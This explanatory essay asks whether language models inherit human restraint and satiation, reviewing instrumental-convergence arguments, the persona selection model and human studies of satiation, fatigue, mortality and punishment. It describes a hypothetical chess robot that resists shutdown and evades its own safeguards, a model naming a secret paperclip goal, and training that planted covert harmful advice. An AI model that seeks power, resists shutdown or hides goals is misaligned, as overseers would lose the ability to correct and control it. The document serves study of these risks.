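# Whether AI systems trained on human text inherit human restraint, satiation and moral limits

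## The question and the ideas behind it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text that people wrote. In doing so they pick up grammar, facts and reasoning, and they may also pick up something like human motives. Human motives usually have limits, because people tire, have enough, fear punishment, feel shame or care about someone else. The classic argument that advanced AI will seek power concerns an agent without such limits, and researchers disagree about whether a system that learned from human writing would be that kind of agent.

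An ambitious official might spend thirty years climbing through a ministry, outmanoeuvre her rivals, enjoy running the place, and retire content at sixty-five. She could have gone for higher office, but she was tired, she had what she wanted, and one or two of the things she would have had to do next disgusted her. An idealised agent with a single goal, for which more power always raises the chance of success, has by this description no reason to retire. It would take over another ministry to raise its chance of success from 98 per cent to 98.1, if doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about.

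The official reached satiation, the point at which more of something stops being attractive or becomes unwelcome. She also showed restraint, which means not taking an available gain, whether from habit, conscience, fear or lack of appetite.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would all find power, resources and survival useful, and so tend to seek them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". He explained the reasoning using the example of a chess robot in a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

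The robot cares only about playing and winning chess. It can't play once somebody switches it off, so it ranks any action that leads to that very low and tries to prevent it. It acquires space, time, energy and matter because they would let it pursue chess more effectively, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom that hurts. It protects its goal from change because a different goal would make every later game worse by its current standard. It also rewrites its own software, since better software would help in all future games. The robot would behave, in Omohundro's words, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though it doesn't value survival or power for their own sake.

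Omohundro also considered what would happen if designers gave the robot a revulsion at altering its own code. He thought a clever enough system would treat the revulsion as one more obstacle, and might build a second agent to alter the code. This argument works only if the revulsion is separate from the robot's goals. If the robot values leaving its code unaltered, it would not want another agent to alter it.

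The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain things make success likelier for agents with many different final goals and in many different circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He also argued that an agent may keep acting even when its goal has a fixed limit. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, but it can't be perfectly certain that it counted right, so it keeps checking and gathers resources for more checks. The checks have diminishing returns, but each is still worth something, so the agent never stops if checking has no downside and there is no better use of its time.

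The conclusion depends on several conditions. The agent has to act as if it were maximising one consistent measure of value, which economists call a utility function. Omohundro expected this because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. He expected a self-improving system to remove such faults. Bostrom thought this pressure was weaker, at least for beliefs, because an agent loses little by holding incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect anyone to offer it bets that exploit them. The agent's goal also has to extend into the future, and further resources have to be easy to acquire. Bostrom granted that an agent with poor technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may find expansion not worthwhile. Finally, the agent can't have other values that weigh heavily against taking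 more.

### Thorstad's objection

The argument depends mostly on that last condition. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into claims that people usually conflate. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

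The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Thorstad calls it "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue things like money and influence so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue some money and some influence, but very few want them to that degree. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not just out of reach.

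Some researchers have tried to supply the missing step with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who modelled an agent moving among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They defined the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *R(s)* is the reward for being in *s* now, *V\** is the total the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the different rewards the agent might have. Power is the ability to get whatever one happens to want. Shutdown has little power because no other state can be reached from it. Turner and colleagues proved that for "most" reward functions the best policy tends to keep options open and so to avoid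 shutdown. "Most" means that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the ways to rearrange those rewards favour staying on as favour switching off.

Thorstad argues that counting relabelled agents reveals little about the agent anyone will build. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those labels were swapped he would rob her, but nobody would conclude that he is close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more relabellings in which he does wrong, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents would then enter Dreamland and stay there, which suggests that either the danger is easy to fix or counting states is not a good way to predict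 how an agent will behave.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) notes that many such theorems concern agents with little moral understanding or moral motivation. Current systems readily show moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of motivation. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank, so his objection applies only to an AI with values that restrain it in a similar way. The dispute therefore depends on where an AI's motives come from.

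### Pretraining, post-training and personas

Bostrom listed inheritance as one way to predict an AI's motives. He suggested that a digital mind made from a human template might keep the human's motivations, even after enhancement. He was thinking of an emulated brain, and he warned that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt its values. Language models instead copy people by learning from their writing.

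Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a vast body of mostly human text. A model that has had no further training is called a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why this simple task teaches a model so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story, it needs some understanding of what the characters believe and want. In their example story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job that he has secretly been pursuing for months. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, had David put his ambition first and write a lukewarm reference.

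David has the opportunity of his career, but the worst he does is send a tepid letter. In most stories of this kind, a model that predicted he would poison Linda would be wrong. In that small sense, the text contains the limit on David's drive as well as the drive itself.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Developers show the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe this process with the persona selection model, an idea they credit to many earlier writers. They think a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide range of personas, meaning characters with traits and apparent motives. These include real people, fictional people, and both real and fictional AI systems.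 In their view, post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character.

One piece of evidence is that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant. The same pattern already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. The idea would also explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways.

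Human text also includes stories about machines with no limits, and a model trained on that text can draw on those characters too. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged such a goal, which is common in stories of AI takeover.

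If the persona selection model is right, dangerous behaviour in AI systems should look familiar. Marks and colleagues expect it to arise from traits like ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment rather than from unpredictable alien drives. That would make warning signs easier to recognise, but the behaviour could still be extreme, because human traits include megalomania.

A later experiment both supports and complicates the idea. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave models extra training on short stories with only human characters. In 100 of 6,000 stories, a helpful character reacts to an insult by slipping harmful advice into friendly help. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of test conversations with users who insulted it, up from 0.3 per cent, and never did so with polite users. In another set of stories, only a character's body language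 hinted at a dislike of spreadsheets, and a second model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Traits passed more readily from characters who resembled the Assistant. The researchers think the influence of purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. The spreadsheet result matters more for the question of inheritance, because an assistant took on a preference that no character had stated. However, the stories were written to concentrate particular traits, and ordinary pretraining text is far more mixed.

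Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona accounts for. Programs have learned to play superhuman chess and Go from random beginnings, through reward alone, with no human character to draw on. The more a language model learns in post-training, the more room there is for goal-seeking that doesn't come from a persona. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a company rewards a model for holding users' attention and the model learns to switch to whichever persona does so best. Each persona could have ordinary human limits and no desire for attention, even if nothing limited the switching. Marks and colleagues did not find the persona selection model a weaker guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression, not a measurement. They consider it plausible that it will stay useful, and also plausible that it will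 become much less so.

### Amodei's case for inherited motives

In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Language models have made that look doubtful. Anthropic says in its plain-language summary, *persona selection model*, that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

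In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this idea against the power-seeking argument. He restates that argument in terms of modern training: a model practises many tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and so the model generalises to seeking power everywhere. He objects that this assumes a system that pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work. He writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects among them. Post-training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model need not work out a method from the goal alone and end up seeking power.

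Amodei does not conclude that models are safe. A power-hungry personality could come from fiction or pretraining, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals. A model might also take moral ideas to extremes and decide that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals. In that case, a model with less of a conscience would be safer. He compares the risk to the way most people follow the values they grew up with, while some fraction do severe harm. His essay and the persona paper are not independent evidence, since both come from Anthropic and Amodei refers to the persona idea as a hypothesis that his researchers are still working out how to test.

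### In the text, learned, and lasting

The question of whether models inherit human limits has three parts. The first is whether those limits appear in the text models are trained on. An official may retire partly because she is physically tired, but her memoirs may record the decision and omit her aching back. Limits set by law, custom and disgrace, however, appear throughout novels and newspapers.

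Do the human limits that a model learns to predict also shape what the assistant does? A model could predict that people stop, well enough to write a convincing scene of the official's last day at the ministry, and still never treat any amount as enough when it acts as an agent.

Inherited limits might not survive further training and greater ability. Rewarding AI systems for results could wear the limits away, and some human restraint may have depended on never having the chance to do worse. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the limits to fail. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he accepts that systems that imitate people are not ruthless by default. But he forecasts that superintelligence will have to get its power from searching for whatever brings about the desired outcome, and that a system doing this will be ruthless by default.

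## Studies of people: how bodies, fatigue and mortality limit what humans want

Most people stop wanting more at some point, but for different reasons, and some of those reasons would do little to restrain an agent that could get more without giving anything up.

### Peaks, slopes and ceilings

With satiation, each extra unit adds value up to a point and takes value away after that. A second bowl of soup may be welcome, for example, but a fifth is unwelcome. With diminishing returns, every unit adds value, but less than the one before. A ceiling is a level of value beyond which further units neither add nor remove any.

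Economists often use a logarithm to model the diminishing value of wealth:

$$u(w)=\log_{10}(w)$$

On this scale, each tenfold rise in wealth adds 1, so $10,000 is worth 4, $100,000 is worth 5 and $100 billion is worth 11. An extra dollar adds about a millionth as much for someone with $10 billion as for someone with $10,000, but it always adds something, so there is no amount at which the owner would rather stop.

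If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, people are careful about risk. On this curve, $1 million, $10 million and $100 million score 6, 7 and 8, so someone with $10 million would gain nothing by swapping it for a coin toss between $1 million and $100 million, even though the toss pays $50.5 million on average. An ambitious person whose taste for power followed the same curve might turn down a risky coup, but she wouldn't turn down a safe one. If she had reached a point where more power added nothing to her satisfaction, she would have no reason to join, though a small bribe of some other kind might persuade her. She would give something up to stay out only if more power made her less satisfied.

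### How a body produces satiation

Hunger and thirst are the clearest cases of a peak. Bodies keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow bounds, a process biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a theory of what makes things rewarding. Each regulated quantity *h* has a set point *h\**, its ideal level. The drive *D* measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for consuming something, *K*, is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

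$$D(H)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n}\qquad r=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

With a single quantity, and *m* and *n* both equal to 1, the drive is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and a portion of food adds 3. If an animal at level 4 eats the portion, it moves to 7 and its distance from the set point falls from 6 to 3, which earns a reward of 3. If the animal is at level 9, the same portion takes it past the set point to 12 and its distance rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1 and the animal is better off not eating.

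In this simple version, a portion is worth as much at level 7 as at level 4, which doesn't fit how hungry animals behave. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer values where *n* is larger than *m* and both exceed 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. The reward for the portion is then 27 at level 4, 9 at level 7 and −3 at level 9. Each portion is worth less as the level rises, and total reward still peaks at the setpoint.

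An older experiment, which Keramati and Gutkin simulated, separated what starts drinking from what ends it. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. The experimenters then replaced that key with another, which gave one group water by mouth and sent the same amount straight into the stomachs of the other group. Only the animals that could taste the water learned to use the new key. But when experimenters combined the two routes, the total amount of water determined when animals stopped, however it got in. On Keramati and Gutkin's theory, animals keep wanting saccharin because it tastes like food but never fills them.

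Satiation requires a quantity with a right level and a reward tied to that level, but it doesn't strictly require a body. The agents in the simulations were programs, and one that started 30 units from its set point never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million moves. A developer could build such a quantity and reward into an AI system, but a system doesn't acquire a set point merely by imitating creatures that have them.

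Set points also leave room for a great deal of acquisition, because animals act before a need arises. In another experiment, animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which chilled them. Over eight days they learned to warm themselves at the signal, and when no injection followed it on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. People also act ahead of need when they buy food while full. Someone who wants only a limited amount of dinner tonight could still want unlimited assurance of future dinners, and money is largely a way to store that kind of assurance.

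### How much money people want

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested whether people's desire for money has a limit. They asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they wanted in it. Participants answered by choosing among hypothetical lotteries with equal odds. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that the money came from luck because people might otherwise choose a modest sum only to avoid the long hours, risk or crime they imagine it would take to get more. The prizes rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

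Someone with logarithmic utility should take the $100 billion, because each step up in the amounts offered adds about the same utility and costs nothing. In every country most people chose less, and the share who chose the $100 billion ranged from 8 to 39 per cent. In 86 per cent of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Most Americans, by contrast, wanted at least €95 million, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

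This is good evidence that not everyone always wants more money, but weaker evidence that people would turn money down. A person who picked $10 million because it was enough might happily accept another $10 million the next day. The lottery question doesn't distinguish people who think more money would be worse from those who think it would be no better. The choice was also hypothetical, and $10 million is so far above what most people ever own that a limit there would seldom change what they do.

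The people who chose the top prize tended to be young and to live in cities, and they valued power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that accept inequality and emphasise group life, such as Indonesia, where almost 40 per cent chose it, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in the United Kingdom. They were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, though Bain reports that they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other people did. Even if they meant it, generosity does not limit how much people want, because someone who hopes to end poverty can find a use for $100 billion more easily than someone who hopes to own a nice house.

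The economist Richard Easterlin had come to the opposite conclusion. He argued that wants grow in step with income, so people keep wanting about two more things than they have. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, objects that Easterlin used selected parts of the data and sometimes substituted education for income. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) analyzed the full set of 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

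Reviewers replied that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want. This is a fair objection, because someone who has a second car and a vacation home may still want a boat, but it weakens Easterlin's argument just as much. Broader questions in the same surveys avoid the problem, and only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

Surveys like these reach few billionaires and no emperors. Plenty of people with more money than they could spend have kept accumulating it, and Napoleon already dominated most of continental Europe when he invaded Russia. Such people are a minority, but they matter out of proportion to their numbers because they keep seeking more after most people would stop. An average limit is therefore poor reassurance about a language model, which has learned to write like these people as well as like those who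 are content with what they have.

### Fatigue as a price

People also stop because continuing gets harder. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021) gave 36 people a series of 216 choices between resting for five seconds to earn one credit and squeezing a handle at 30 to 48 per cent of their full strength to earn six to ten. In an earlier round, participants had to carry out only a random tenth of their choices, so they stayed fresh, and they accepted each of these offers at least 95.4 per cent of the time. Once they had to carry out every choice, they began to refuse, especially when the offer was a hard squeeze for six credits. They were still strong enough to do it, and succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the squeezes they attempted.

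Müller and colleagues explained the choices with two kinds of fatigue. One builds up with effort and fades after a few seconds of rest, while the other builds up more slowly and lasts the whole session. Both make people weigh effort more heavily against the reward. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020) likewise found that exertion made people weigh further exertion more heavily.

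Fatigue may make people less willing to work for a reward without making them want it less. *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) found that more fatigued people were less willing to take on demanding mental tasks, but found no evidence that fatigue made them less sensitive to rewards. This limit disappears when someone else does the work, which is one reason rulers with large staffs can pursue more than their own energy would allow.

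Mental fatigue is harder to explain, because it doesn't simply track how much work someone has done. *Towards a domain-general mechanistic model of fatigue* (2026) describes a study in which 48 people, 31 of whom had had a brain injury, did a hard memory task and a trivial letter-recognition task. The researchers expected the hard task to be more tiring, but participants reported about the same fatigue from both. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban and Myers argue that the unpleasant feeling of effort measures what else the mind could be doing. They reject the idea that mental effort drains a physical resource. Their account would explain why a trivial task can be tiring, but philosophers disagree about it, and critics claim in *When do we experience effort?* (2026) to have two decisive objections.

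If the account is right, something like mental fatigue depends on having several goals and too little attention to pursue them all at once, not on having muscles. An AI system might be in that position, but one that can run many copies of itself would be much less constrained.

### When a bounded goal justifies more resources

Bostrom's argument about bounded goals also depends on whether the agent prefers to avoid effort. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has a bounded goal, but more resources can nearly always raise the *probability* that it has reached that goal.

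Suppose success is worth 1, the agent is 99 per cent sure it has succeeded, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount is then worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If recounting has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop. If each recount also subtracts 0.0005 on the same scale, the agent stops after two.

The penalty also rules out grander plans. Recounting can add at most 0.01, because the agent had only that much doubt, so no plan with a penalty above 0.01 is worthwhile, including turning the planet into counting machines. Logarithmic utility doesn't rule out such plans, because each tenfold rise in resources adds another unit of utility, and a large enough gain outweighs any fixed penalty.

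Recounting becomes harder for people as it becomes less useful. By the fortieth recount, a human clerk is tired, bored and hungry. An AI system's recounts use electricity, but its developer pays for that, and the expense stops the agent only if the agent's own objective counts it as a loss. The agent might also use a few resources to build an automatic counter that makes every later check almost effortless. A drawback therefore limits recounting only if it matters to the agent's objective and the agent can't engineer it away. Other goals can provide such a drawback, since counting takes time from them. A deadline can also limit recounting, because an agent whose only goal is for 32 paperclips to exist at midnight has nothing left to secure after midnight.

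People with modest wants behave a little like Bostrom's agent when they save. A couple who need $40,000 a year can always find a reason for a bigger fund, such as inflation, illness or living past 100. They stop partly because saving is tiresome and they won't live forever.

### Shorter futures and the acceptance of death

*The Theory Behind the Age-Related Positivity Effect* (Reed and Carstensen, 2012) describes socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that people's goals depend on how much time they think they have left. People who expect a long future favour goals whose benefits come later, such as gathering knowledge and widening their horizons, while people who expect a short one favour emotional satisfaction and meaning. Age matters mainly because it changes this expectation. After the September 11 attacks, and during the SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, differences between the goals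 of younger and older people disappeared.

The change can also go the other way when people imagine having more time. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bring the Family Address*, the usual difference between older and younger people's preferences for certain advertisements vanished among participants who imagined their doctor telling them about an advance that would give them 20 more years of life than they had expected. *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* (2023) reports that young adults at the height of the pandemic preferred the company of people they were close to, just as older adults did. Once vaccines were available, the young adults went back to preferring new acquaintances.

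These studies concern whom people want to see and what they pay attention to, but someone who turns towards her family may still refuse to step down as chair. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, also acknowledge several studies in which a shorter perceived future did not bring better emotional well-being, and some in which it predicted worse well-being. Still, if the theory is broadly right, an agent that expects to run indefinitely has the outlook of a young person, and nothing in its future would prompt it to scale back its goals.

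People also limit how much they want to survive. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it could play no chess afterwards. Older people often value life for what it contains too, but they care less about prolonging it when its contents get worse. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* (2025) found that 77 per cent of participants gave less weight to life expectancy than to keeping their independence. *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, a much smaller study of 29 patients, found that extending life was the most important goal for 7 of the 15 in the early phase of the disease and 3 of the 14 in the late phase. New symptoms or the death of a close relative could change a patient's goals.

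Not everyone finds life extension acceptable. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* reports that students gave life-extension techniques an average ethics rating of about 40, while committed supporters gave them 99.

People also sometimes put others ahead of their own comfort. *Public preferences and priorities for end-of-life care in Kenya* reports a street survey that asked 200 people to imagine having a serious illness with little time left. On average, they ranked sparing their relatives and friends distress above relieving their own pain. This sacrifice was mild and imagined, but people also make real ones. In March 1912 Lawrence Oates, crippled by frostbite on the way back from the South Pole, walked out of the tent into a blizzard so that he would stop slowing his companions down.

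Sacrifice of this kind is compatible with instrumental convergence, because survival is only a means and Oates thought dying would serve his goal better than living. But it shows that a drive to survive can be strong in nearly every situation and still be outweighed by something else.

### Which limits can pass through writing

Bodily satiation is the hardest of these limits to learn from text. Dinner guests in novels often refuse a third helping, and a language model can learn to predict the refusal. But the guest refuses because of how full she is, which the novelist doesn't report, and an agent buying computer time has no equivalent signal that it has had enough. Fatigue is similar. A model can learn that a character who has worked for fourteen hours makes mistakes and goes to bed, but the model itself doesn't tire as it works.

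Ideas about how much money is enough should be far easier to pass on in writing. Nearly 8,000 people named a sum for their ideal life, and very few can have lived with that much money, so their answers didn't come from a bodily signal. The typical sum varied about a hundredfold between India and the United States, and Bain reports that the share of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Human bodies don't vary that much between countries or change that fast. People evidently learn a good part of what counts as enough from one another, through things like advertisements, novels and their parents' advice, and much of that is language.

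The written record, though, overrepresents ambition. Few biographies are about contented shopkeepers, and advertisers pay for a great deal of text designed to make people want more. A model trained on this record could learn that ambition is normal and contentment is rare, or that contentment belongs to minor characters.

The effect of mortality lies somewhere in between. Imagining 20 extra years of life changed people's preferences, so the effect depends on a belief about the future, and a model could learn which goals go with that belief. It would then have to apply what it learned to itself. A model playing a dying grandmother might want only her family around her, while the same model, working as an assistant with no expected end, might take on the goals of someone with unlimited time.

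Sacrifice for others requires only something that matters more than staying alive, and doesn't depend on having a tired body or a short life. People who witness a sacrifice also want to explain it, so they leave a full record of the reasons for it. Oates died in the snow and nobody found his body, but Scott wrote in his diary what Oates had done and why.

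## Studies of people: norms, punishment and the effects of power

An ambitious official may stop seeking power because she has enough, because she thinks going further would be wrong, or because her colleagues would punish her. The last reason disappears if she becomes strong enough to ignore them. Economists have tried to tell these reasons apart by giving people small sums of money and varying who can see what they do and who can retaliate.

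### The public goods game

In a public goods game, four players hold 20 tokens each and privately decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whoever paid in. A player who gives *g* tokens therefore ends with

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j$$

Each token a player gives returns 0.4 to her, so she loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. If all four give everything, each ends with 32. If one keeps her tokens while the others give everything, she ends with 44 and they end with 24 each. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 20. A player who wants only to maximize her own tokens should give nothing, whatever the others do.

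Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment. In some sessions a computer reshuffled the groups every round, so players almost never met again, while in others the same four people stayed together. In the punishment version, players saw what each group member had given and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Two points cost the punisher 2 tokens, and ten points cost 30.

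Suppose the three givers in the earlier example each spend 2 tokens on punishing the free-rider. The six punishment points they buy remove 60 per cent of his 44 tokens and leave him with 17.6, when he could have had 32 by giving everything. But a selfish giver would never spend 2 tokens to punish a stranger, because any improvement in the stranger's behaviour would benefit somebody else. If everyone were selfish, nobody would punish or fear punishment, and the new rule would have no effect.

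It changed a great deal. The table shows how many of their 20 tokens players gave on average.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round without punishment, 75 per cent of players in the reshuffled groups gave nothing, as did 53 per cent in the fixed groups. With punishment, 82.5 per cent of players in the same fixed groups gave all 20 tokens in the last round. Contributions jumped in the first round after punishment was allowed and fell in the first round after it was removed, so players were responding to whether others could punish them before anyone had acted under the new rule.

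In the opening round, groups earned roughly 40 per cent less with punishment than without it, and they earned more only once the threat of punishment had become credible. Players who gave far less than the others received the most punishment points, and most of those who were punished gave more in the next round.

The threat of punishment depended on an inner motive, because the punishers paid to punish and got nothing in return. Fehr and Gächter think the motive was anger. They asked other students to imagine giving 16 tokens and then meeting a group member who had given 2, and the median student rated their anger at 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. When asked to imagine being the free-rider, the median student expected the others' anger to be 7.

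Players were not purely selfish even without punishment. In earlier experiments of this kind, people typically began by giving 40 to 60 per cent of what they had, and gave less as the rounds went on. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who are willing to give if others do, but want to give slightly less than they do. If everyone gives nine-tenths of the previous round's average, a group that starts by giving 10 tokens each will be giving fewer than 4 each by the tenth round, though nobody's values have changed. *Social Norms Human Cooperation* adds that a substantial minority never contribute anything, which speeds up the decline.

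### Giving when nobody can answer

A player in a public goods game may give in the hope that others will follow. The dictator game removes that motive, because one player receives some money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) reports that, across the experiments it pooled, 64 per cent of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28 per cent of the money.

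In a dictator game, the player who decides how to divide the money (the "dictator") may care what the experimenter thinks. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues that anyone who could safely be unjust would be. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) came close to testing this by making dictators' choices anonymous. Each dictator received ten £1 coins and ten metal discs of the same size and weight, sealed any ten of the twenty pieces in an envelope, and dropped it in a box on the way out. Nobody could tell who had returned only discs. The experimenters then posted the coins to people chosen at random from British phone directories. Some recipients also got the instructions, so they could see how a stranger had treated them, while others got the coins without explanation.

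Of the 36 dictators whose recipients got the instructions, 15 gave something, and the average gift across all 36 was 10.3 per cent. When recipients knew nothing, 13 of 36 gave, and the average was 9.4 per cent. In a well-known earlier experiment with less anonymity, 70 per cent gave and recipients received 24 per cent on average. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more than half of ordinary giving depends on being seen and that some of the rest remains even when the recipient doesn't know there was a giver. Koch and Normann list sympathy, guilt, a warm glow and a wish to think well of oneself as possible reasons. Another would be Approval Reward, a drive Steven Byrnes proposes, which makes it feel good to do what admired people would approve of.

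Other changes to the dictator game remove nearly all giving. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) cites an experiment in which 97 per cent of dictators kept everything when they were anonymous, the stakes were high and they had earned the money. Koch and Normann's dictators still knew they were in an experiment. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a study, described in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, on people at a Las Vegas bus stop who did not know they were in one. A man who said he was late for the airport offered them $20 in casino chips while a second stranger stood nearby talking on the phone. According to the abstract reproduced by Decision Science News, nobody gave the second stranger anything.

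Keeping a windfall breaks no rule that most people recognise, so this result doesn't settle the matter in Glaucon's favour. Taking somebody else's money is a better test of restraint. In an experiment by the economist John List, dictators could give money to the other player or take up to $5 from them. More than 60 per cent took some, and only about a tenth gave. But when both players had earned their money, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. People seem to respect what others have earned more reliably than they give, at least when only a few dollars are at stake.

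People also give more when they know something about the recipient. In *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, Bohnet and Frey let dictators identify the recipients and learn a little about them, while recipients could not identify the dictators. The average gift rose to about half of the money. The recipients were still powerless, so fear of them can't explain the rise.

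These percentages may not predict how people behave in daily life. In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking compared how the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, behaved in games and in daily life. How much people gave in the games did not robustly predict how they shared food, worked with others or contributed to a feast.

### Foragers who restrain would-be rulers

Every player in Fehr and Gächter's game could pay to reduce any other player's earnings, and the price was the same for everyone. If nobody could have reduced a free-rider's earnings, he would have kept his 44 tokens. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people maintained a similar balance of power for most of human history, and that this took constant work.

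Boehm surveyed descriptions of dozens of small societies for *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), and developed the argument in his book *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). Mobile foragers usually had no chief who could give orders. Boehm argued that bands had ambitious members, but the others kept them from taking charge by watching for anyone who began to boast, bully or give commands, and acting together to stop him. They began with gossip and ridicule. If that failed, they ignored his orders, shunned him or moved camp without him, and in extreme cases they killed him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people would tell a successful hunter that his kill was hardly worth carrying home. They explained to the anthropologist Richard Lee that praise would make the hunter proud.

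Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the weaker members jointly dominate the strong. It works only if no individual is too strong for the others combined. Humans meet that condition fairly well, because even the strongest man in a band has to sleep, and anyone with a poisoned arrow can kill him.

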